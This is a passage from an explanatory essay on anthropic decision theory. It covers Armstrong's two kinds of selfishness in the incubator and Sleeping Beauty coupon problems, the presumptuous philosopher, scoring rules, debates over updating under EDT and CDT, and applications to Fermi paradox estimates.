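Armstrong suspected that the result depended on the gnomes, so he tested this by changing only the goals of the gnome with the empty cell. If it adopts the goal of the nearest human, the first term becomes 1/4(−x) and the price falls to 1/2. If it hates that human, the term becomes 1/4(x) and the gnomes will recommend any price below £1. lackofcheese replied that a selfish human should ignore such gnomes' advice, because they care about a world to which she is indifferent.

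Armstrong also had an independent argument for 1/2. In 2011 he suggested modelling a selfish agent as an even mixture of a selfless agent and one that opposes its copy. In the 2014 discussion he mixed a total utilitarian with a hater, who wants money for herself but wants her copy to lose it. On tails, the total utilitarian values the purchase at 2(1 − x) and the hater values it at 0, which averages to the selfish agent's 1 − x. On heads, both value it at −x. The hater would never buy the coupon, so the mixture must pay less than the total utilitarian.

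Beluga replied that the mixture does not work once the empty cell is included. The total utilitarian still cares about the loss in the other cell, the selfish agent does not, and a hater who hates only in worlds where she exists does not cancel that concern. The mixture is selfish only if its "total utilitarian" also stops caring in worlds where she does not exist, and that agent pays 4/5.

Armstrong later realized that his comparison of selfish agents with average utilitarians had left out how a selfish agent values a world where it doesn't exist. The two receive the same payoffs in every world where they do exist.

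### Two ways of being selfish

Armstrong's solution was to accept both prices. He worked it out later in 2014 and included it in the 2017 revision. Suppose the two people created on tails are Jack and Roger. On heads, the machine creates either Jack or Roger with equal probability. The table shows what Jack gets from buying the coupon under each kind of selfishness. If he refuses, he gets zero in every case.

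| World | Probability | Physically selfish Jack | Psychologically selfish Jack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads, only Jack exists | 1/4 | −x | −x |
| Heads, only Roger exists | 1/4 | 0 | −x |
| Tails, both exist | 1/2 | 1 − x | 1 − x |

Physically selfish Jack expects 1/2 − 3x/4 and pays up to 2/3, while psychologically selfish Jack expects 1/2 − x and pays up to 1/2. They disagree only about the heads world that contains Roger. Physically selfish Jack is indifferent to that world because he doesn't exist in it. Psychologically selfish Jack counts Roger's loss as his own because he sees no real difference between existing there himself and having an exact copy exist there in his place.

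The choice of zero as Jack's utility in the world without him is arbitrary. Any other constant would give the same price, because it would be the same whether or not he buys. As lackofcheese noted, the constant would matter if Jack's decision affected his chances of existing.

The two kinds of selfishness correspond to two families of views about personal identity. Psychological views hold that you are whoever inherits your memories, beliefs and other mental features, while bodily views hold that you are whoever has your body or is the same living organism. A psychologically selfish agent would happily step into a teleporter that scanned him, built a copy elsewhere and destroyed the original. A physically selfish agent might refuse, but we would have to specify his values further to be sure. In the most extreme version, he cares about no future self and would walk off a cliff, because he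 would regard the person who hit the ground as someone else.

Armstrong also allows for partial identity, which gives prices in between. If Jack gives Roger's loss a fraction k of the weight he gives his own, his price is 2/(3 + k). At k = 1/2 he pays about 57p.

Treating identity as a matter of what we value also makes some old puzzles less troubling. A student pays a library fine. As a middle-aged lawyer she remembers paying it, and as an old woman she remembers being a lawyer but has forgotten the fine. If memory makes someone the same person, the student is the lawyer and the lawyer is the old woman, but the old woman is not the student. Armstrong instead asks whom each of them cares about. The student may care about all three, while the old woman cares only about herself and the lawyer, and these values are inelegant but not contradictory. Similarly, a court need not decide whether a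 criminal who has lost his memory is still the same person. If he cared about his future self when he committed the crime, the prospect of punishment could have deterred him.

Armstrong concludes that "selfish" is only a partial definition. It covers what someone values when he has a single line of future selves, and both Jacks fit it there. We have to extend it to cover copies and worlds where he doesn't exist, and Armstrong thinks it pointless to argue over which extension is correct. One commenter objected that this doesn't follow, because people who agree that sparrows and crows are birds may argue when they first see a penguin, but there could still be a best answer about whether it is one. Armstrong has shown that both extensions are consistent. That explains the two prices, but it doesn't show that neither extension is more natural.

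In 2023, Wei Dai's *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever* still listed selfish values among the open problems. UDT's utility function ranks whole worlds and has no place for "me", yet people seem to have values that refer to themselves. Wei Dai also asks whether rival approaches to anthropic reasoning really amount to different preferences and, if so, where those preferences come from. Armstrong had already offered an evolutionary answer, which is that genes do better when their carrier looks after its own future. In humans, a continuous body, memory and self-concern have always gone together, so evolution explains why we are selfish in ordinary life but has never selected between the two Jacks.

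A reply to Wei Dai's post argued that precommitting to care about your copies is always sensible, so not doing so is irrational. Armstrong had made a similar point about an agent who expects to be duplicated, since such an agent does better if its duplicates cooperate. In the incubator, though, nobody exists early enough to make the commitment.

lackofcheese, meanwhile, had one more objection to the halfer's price. Imagine a selfish agent who values his own happiness, averaged over all the people in a world who might be him for all he can tell. Before he knows his name, he pays 1/2. If he learns that he is Jack, he stops considering the world with only Roger. That leaves heads with a weight of 1/4 and tails with 1/2, so he will pay 2/3. He would also pay 2/3 if he learned that he was Roger. He knows that he must be one or the other, so it is strange that he should have to hear which before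 he will pay it.

Armstrong replied that the puzzle disappears if the agent takes account of linked decisions, because he then settles on one price and keeps to it. He added that thirders who ignore linked decisions have a similar problem. If each copy can put on a film that both will enjoy, a thirder who does not yet know who he is will count the benefit twice.

lackofcheese thought that linking made matters worse. Jack now refuses a coupon at 55p that he would like to buy, because he committed himself to 50p before he knew his name. UDT does sometimes require an agent to give something up so that he would have gained more had things gone differently. But if this agent had turned out to be Roger, he would have wanted the coupon at 55p as well, so his restraint helps neither of them.

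Armstrong then blamed the utility function, which averages over copies as a halfer would but leaves out worlds without the agent as a thirder would. He and lackofcheese agreed that the objection applies only to halfers who combine the two. It doesn't apply to psychologically selfish Jack, because even after he learns his name, he still cares about the 55p that Roger would lose on heads, and so has a reason to refuse.

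## How the types are used and contested in debates over anthropic probability

### The presumptuous philosopher

Nick Bostrom devised the presumptuous philosopher thought experiment as an objection to SIA. In it, physicists have narrowed the possibilities to two universes, and nothing yet favours either. One contains a trillion observers and the other a trillion trillion trillion. As the physicists prepare the deciding experiment, a philosopher tells them it is unnecessary. He believes SIA, which favours universes with more observers, so he is already almost certain that the larger one is real. He would keep betting on it even if the experiment strongly favoured the smaller one.

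The argument depends on how many philosophers there are. If each universe contained only one, SIA would favour neither, because the extra observers would not be in his position. Armstrong therefore supposes that there is one philosopher in the small universe and N = 10²⁴ in the large one. Someone offers each of them a coupon that pays £1 if the universe is large. This is Beauty's coupon with N copies on tails instead of two. A total utilitarian breaks even when

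1/2(−x) + 1/2 · N(1 − x) = 0,

which gives x = N/(N + 1), or £1 less about 10⁻²⁴ of a pound. Armstrong thinks this is no stranger than any other long shot with enormous stakes, since 10²⁴ philosophers collect if the universe is large and only one loses if it is small. A psychologically selfish philosopher counts one loss against one gain, so he pays 1/2.

The Sleeping Beauty and Presumptuous Philosopher problems have the same structure, but people react to them differently. Armstrong suggests that this is because people tend to assume that Beauty shares a goal with her other awakening, but that the philosopher is betting for himself.

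In the 2017 paper, Armstrong writes that a selfish philosopher bets at even odds, without saying which kind of selfishness he means. A physically selfish philosopher does not. Suppose that the philosopher in the small universe is equally likely to be any of the N who would exist in the large one. Each of them then has only a 1/N chance of existing if the universe is small, and breaks even when

1/2 · 1/N(−x) + 1/2(1 − x) = 0.

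The price is again N/(N + 1). When N = 2, this is 2/3, the same price that physically selfish Jack pays. A physically selfish philosopher would pay 1/2 only if he were sure to exist in both universes.

Armstrong's defence of the altruist does not apply to this philosopher, who counts only his own winnings. He pays nearly £1 because, if the universe is small, the person who loses the money is almost certainly someone else. Even if an experiment favoured the small universe by a million to one, he would still pay within about 10⁻¹⁸ of a pound of the full £1. He bets just as Bostrom's philosopher does, though he need not believe anything odd about the universe.

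Joe Carlsmith, who prefers SIA to SSA, is more willing to accept the original conclusion. He calls it a strong candidate for a "good bullet", an unwelcome result worth accepting because avoiding it leads to worse ones. He sees it as basically the thirder's answer to Sleeping Beauty with larger numbers.

### Who gains from the deciders' choice

Values can change the right choice even when there are no copies and nobody doubts who exists. In Psy-Kosh's problem, the better answer is "nay" when the money goes to charity and "yea" when the deciders keep it.

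Compared with "nay", "yea" pays $600 less on heads and $300 more on tails. The charity receives one payment either way, so "yea" costs it an average of $150. But if the deciders keep the money, one person loses $600 on heads and nine people gain $300 each on tails, so the group gains an average of $1,050, or $105 per participant. Armstrong imagined a version in which the money still goes to charity but only the deciders get any satisfaction from it, and he noted that the result resembles SIA-like betting. In the calculation, being a non-decider who gets nothing either way is equivalent to not existing for physically selfish Jack.

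In both versions, a person who learns that she is a decider should think tails 90% likely. If she keeps the money, she can use that figure to make the right choice. She had an even chance of being a decider, so learning that she is one doubles the value of both answers to her, and "yea" remains the better choice. If the money goes to charity, she will choose wrongly if she uses the same figure without dividing the credit. This supports Armstrong's claim that a probability does not settle what to do. It also gives his critics an example in which changing a person's values reverses her decision without changing her belief.

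### Frequencies and scoring rules

Wei Dai remarked that UDT "converts anthropic reasoning problems into ethical problems". A commenter replied that some of these problems must have definite answers. The commenter argued that if you go through many experiments in which you are copied, you will observe some outcomes more often than others, and that a theory should predict how often.

Wei Dai answered with an experiment in which the remembered frequency is a poor guide to betting. Each round begins with one subject, A. The experimenter makes two copies, B and C, and asks all three to guess whether they are A. The experimenter then tells them the answer and makes another copy of each, who gets a cake if the guess was right. At the end of the round, only A survives. After many rounds, A remembers having been A every time. Yet if all three guess "not A", their copies get two cakes a round, compared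 with one if they all guess "A". The commenter called it cheating to delete observers, and pointed out that only a third of the subjects who learned their labels were A. Both frequencies are correct, because this one includes the deleted subjects and the one A remembers does not.

A commenter on *Anthropical Motte and Bailey in two versions of Sleeping Beauty* proposed a case in which no copies are deleted. Every night, someone tosses a coin. On heads you sleep undisturbed, and on tails a machine cuts you in two and rebuilds each half into a complete person. The commenter expected you to count about as many heads as tails over time. This holds if we follow one line of copies, choosing at random at each split. But if every copy repeats the experiment and we pool all their memories after many nights, about two-thirds of the remembered tosses are tails.

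Armstrong often heard a similar complaint: what do we really expect to see when we look at the stars? In *Anthropics and Fermi*, he answers with proper scoring rules, which penalise forecasts in such a way that honest ones do best. Suppose Beauty gives tails probability q and her penalty is the square of her error. If we add the copies' penalties, the expected total is

1/2 · q² + 1/2 · 2(1 − q)²,

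which is smallest at q = 2/3. If we average them, the 2 disappears and the best forecast is 1/2. The same choice affects estimates of how common life is, and Armstrong concludes that intelligent life in the universe has no single well-defined probability.

Ape in the Coat, the LessWrong user who wrote *Anthropical Motte and Bailey*, objects to treating such a score as the chance of heads. In the Monty Hall problem, a contestant who switches doors has a 2/3 chance of winning because switching wins two games in three, but Beauty's 2/3 for tails comes from counting her twice when the coin falls tails. If the people in the incubator care about each other, they have a reason to count both guesses, but this changes the value of being right and gives them no new information about the coin. Someone who thought tails twice as likely and also counted every guess would put heads at 1/5, through the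 double counting behind the 80p coupon.

This charge applies to thirders who defend a belief by appealing to altruism, but not to Armstrong's agents, who use 1/2 for the coin whatever they care about. One commenter defended the thirder position without appealing to altruism, arguing that a simulation of the incubator should first choose a room at random and find it occupied. The two rooms and two coin results give four equally likely possibilities. Finding someone in the room rules out Room 2 on heads, which leaves tails with probability 2/3. Ape in the Coat replied that this treats each person as a random draw from a set of possible people, which nothing in the experiment justifies.

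### Two cases with chocolate bars

Another commenter objected that Armstrong's types cannot replace ordinary expected utility, even for an agent who only wants chocolate bars for itself. In the commenter's example, there is one person if a coin lands heads and two if it lands tails, and a winning bet on tails pays one bar. The coin is fair in both cases below, but the chance of being each person differs.

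| | Case 1 | Case 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of being the person on heads | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| Chance of being each person on tails | 1/3 | 1/4 |
| Price that maximises one's own expected bars | 2/3 | 1/2 |
| Price if the agent averages over copies | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Price if the agent adds copies' winnings | 2/3 | 2/3 |

Averaging gives too low a price in case 1, and adding gives too high a price in case 2. The commenter concluded that no single type of preference gives the right price in both cases.

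Armstrong replied that the cases were underspecified, because the commenter had given anthropic probabilities without the theory behind them. If the probabilities came from SSA, the coin in case 1 must be biased to land tails two times in three, and if they came from SIA, the coin in case 2 must be biased to land heads two times in three.

His two kinds of selfishness strengthen this reply. A psychologically selfish agent pays the best price in both cases if the probabilities come from SSA, and a physically selfish agent does so if they come from SIA. In case 2, for example, the physically selfish agent solves 2/3 · 1/2(−x) + 1/3(1 − x) = 0 and pays 1/2.

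The commenter then varied the evidence, proposing a case in which people have been awake for four hours on tails and three and a half on heads, and their sense of time is right three times in four. Armstrong said that his theory can use such evidence, since it avoids only the probabilities on which SIA and SSA disagree. If it feels like four hours, an average utilitarian should pay 3/4. A total utilitarian solves 1/2 · 1/4(−x) + 1/2 · 2 · 3/4(1 − x) = 0 and pays 6/7.

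These answers will not satisfy someone who thinks there is a further fact about how likely I am to be each person, one that could vary while the coin and the number of people stayed the same. Armstrong's theory includes no such fact, and he challenged the commenter to describe evidence that would reveal one without also changing an outside observer's opinion.

### Keeping beliefs separate from values

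Carlsmith accepts that believers in SIA can make bets they would earlier have wanted to rule out. He first responds that they can choose their policy with an updateless decision theory and keep a separate account of what the evidence supports. People who are selfish, or who reject updateless reasoning, can still wonder whether to believe the Doomsday argument, and he does not want to make them settle their ethics first. He also reports an objection from Carl Shulman, who compared believing in SIA but acting otherwise to being a Democrat who opposes every Democratic policy. Carlsmith allows that something like this may turn out to be right.

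Anthony DiGiovanni (2024), in *In defense of anthropically updating EDT*, goes further and defends acting on the updated beliefs. (EDT is evidential decision theory.) He considers a Dutch book by Rachael Briggs, which works with the following amounts. On Sunday, Beauty accepts a bet that wins $15.60 on heads and loses $14.70 on tails. Each time she wakes, she can take another that loses $19.70 on heads and wins $5.30 on tails. If she is a thirder and counts both awakenings' winnings, she values the second bet at

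1/3(−19.70) + 2/3(10.60),

or 50 cents, and accepts. She ends up $4.10 poorer whichever way the coin fell.

DiGiovanni replies that if Beauty can bind herself on Sunday, she will commit to taking only the first bet. If she can't, she wakes up with good reason to think tails likely, and he sees no reason for her to give weight to a toss outcome that did not happen. He therefore rejects the consistency that Armstrong's theory requires, but admits he has no argument against someone who takes it as a basic principle.

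His other argument bears more directly on the types. Ten people enter a room and a coin is tossed. If it lands heads, one of them, chosen at random, gets a red jacket; if it lands tails, all ten do. Anyone with a jacket may accept a deal that pays $5 on heads and costs $1 on tails. A selfish person who sees her jacket but refuses to update values the deal at 1/2(5) − 1/2(1), or $2. Before the toss, she would have expected to lose 25 cents by planning to accept, since she had only a 1/10 chance of a jacket on heads. If she updates, she thinks tails ten times as likely as heads and correctly refuses.

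Suppose the ten people share their winnings and their decisions are linked. Without updating, they value the deal at 1/2(5) − 1/2(10), a loss of $2.50, so they also refuse. In other cases, such as Psy-Kosh's charity problem, updating would lead people who share their winnings to make the wrong decision. If we chose our beliefs according to the bets they lead us to make, we would have to update when we were selfish and stop updating when we became altruistic. DiGiovanni finds this bizarre and knows of no other subject on which beliefs should depend on values in that way.

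Armstrong's rule does not require it either. A selfish participant can follow the policy that looked best before the toss and refuse the deal whatever she believes about her jacket, so we cannot infer from her refusal what she ought to believe.

In the comments, Wei Dai suggested that updating on anthropic evidence might be correct only for people with indexical values. He argued that many agents will have reason to make themselves updateless and give up such values, so it would be odd if almost nobody reasoned correctly. DiGiovanni answered that those agents would be bound by earlier commitments, but he had made none. Ape in the Coat objected that the extra copy on tails should count in either the probability or the utility, not both, just as a recipe for purple needs red paint only once. DiGiovanni rejected the comparison because SIA is about what to believe and evidential decision theory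 is about what to do.

There is also mathematical support for keeping beliefs and values apart. In *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (2024), Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer require a theory of self-locating belief to give the same probabilities whatever the agent's utility function. They then ask whether an agent with such beliefs who uses causal decision theory (CDT) can follow the policy that was best in advance. Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein showed in 1997 that this is possible with exact copies if the agent uses a form of SIA. Cooper and colleagues extend the result to other things that depend on the agent's policy, such as a predictor or a similar but not identical twin, provided that these respond smoothly to small changes in the policy.

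Beauty can pay the halfer's price without holding the halfer's belief. If she gives tails probability 2/3 and counts only what her own purchase causes, she will pay up to 2/3 as a total utilitarian. As an average utilitarian she will pay only up to 1/2, because one purchase on tails raises the average by only half of 1 − x, where x is the price. The two agents differ only in their values. The result shows that an average utilitarian's bets are no evidence for SSA, but it does not show that SIA is true, since SSA with joint responsibility gives the same two prices.

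The theorem shows that a causal reasoner could settle on the best policy, but it may also be able to settle on others. In one example, Dorothea plays a prisoner's dilemma against her twin Theodora, who must decide twice, with amnesia in between. Dorothea could settle on cooperating about 88% of the time, which is best, about 36% of the time, which is worst, or never. If the dependence can jump suddenly, Cooper and colleagues prove that in some problems no reasonable theory of self-locating belief supports the best policy. Their model also assigns utility to the final outcome as a whole, so it covers agents that agree with their copies about how good an outcome is, but not selfish copies who value the same outcome differently.

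### Estimates of alien civilisations

The choice of type has practical consequences in work on the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why we see no sign of other civilisations. The February 2015 update to Reducing Suffering's *Ranking explanations of the Fermi paradox* uses Armstrong's theory and suggests acting roughly as if Earth were fairly rare, but not extremely rare.

In *Quantifying anthropic effects on the Fermi paradox* (2019), Lukas Finnveden combines SIA, which favours a universe full of civilisations, with the fact that we see no others, which limits how common they can be. He expects other civilisations to have colonised 95% of the space we could reach before we get there. He finds that total utilitarians who treat their decisions as linked to those of their copies should act much as if this were true, even without accepting SIA, because in a crowded universe many copies make the same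 choice.

A world with more copies does not always deserve more weight. If no civilisation ever leaves its solar system, life could be very common without our noticing, so we could have a vast number of copies, but each would affect very little. Finnveden argues that the larger number of copies and the smaller effect of each roughly cancel for a total utilitarian who cares mainly about the long-term future.

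In a comment on Finnveden's work, Armstrong described a case where total utilitarians and believers in SIA disagree. On one hypothesis, only Earth has life, and it was certain to arise here. On the other, every planet has a 50% chance of life. SIA favours the first hypothesis by two to one, because life on Earth is twice as likely if it is true. But a total utilitarian cares about everyone who reasons as we do, even if they evolved on a different kind of planet. There are far more of these people if the second hypothesis is true, so that hypothesis matters far more to her decision. Total utilitarians and believers in SIA agree in Sleeping Beauty because everyone whose decision is linked with Beauty's has the same evidence as she does.

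Tristan Cook distinguished total from average utilitarians in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Replicating and extending the grabby aliens model* (2022), a study of civilisations that expand at close to the speed of light. *Decision-Relevance of worlds and ADT implementations*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, sets out his weights. Both types weight a world by its probability multiplied by the number of their copies in civilisations that go on to expand. Total utilitarians also multiply by the resources those civilisations will control, and average utilitarians by those civilisations' share of the resources that all expanding civilisations control.

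According to the same post, Finnveden and Cook both apply Armstrong's theory, but Finnveden weights worlds by the number of copies, while Cook also weights them by resources. Suppose that one world has a single copy of our civilisation, which will control a hundred galaxies, and another has a hundred copies, which will control one galaxy each. Counting copies gives the second world a hundred times the weight of the first, but counting the total resources they control gives the two worlds equal weight.
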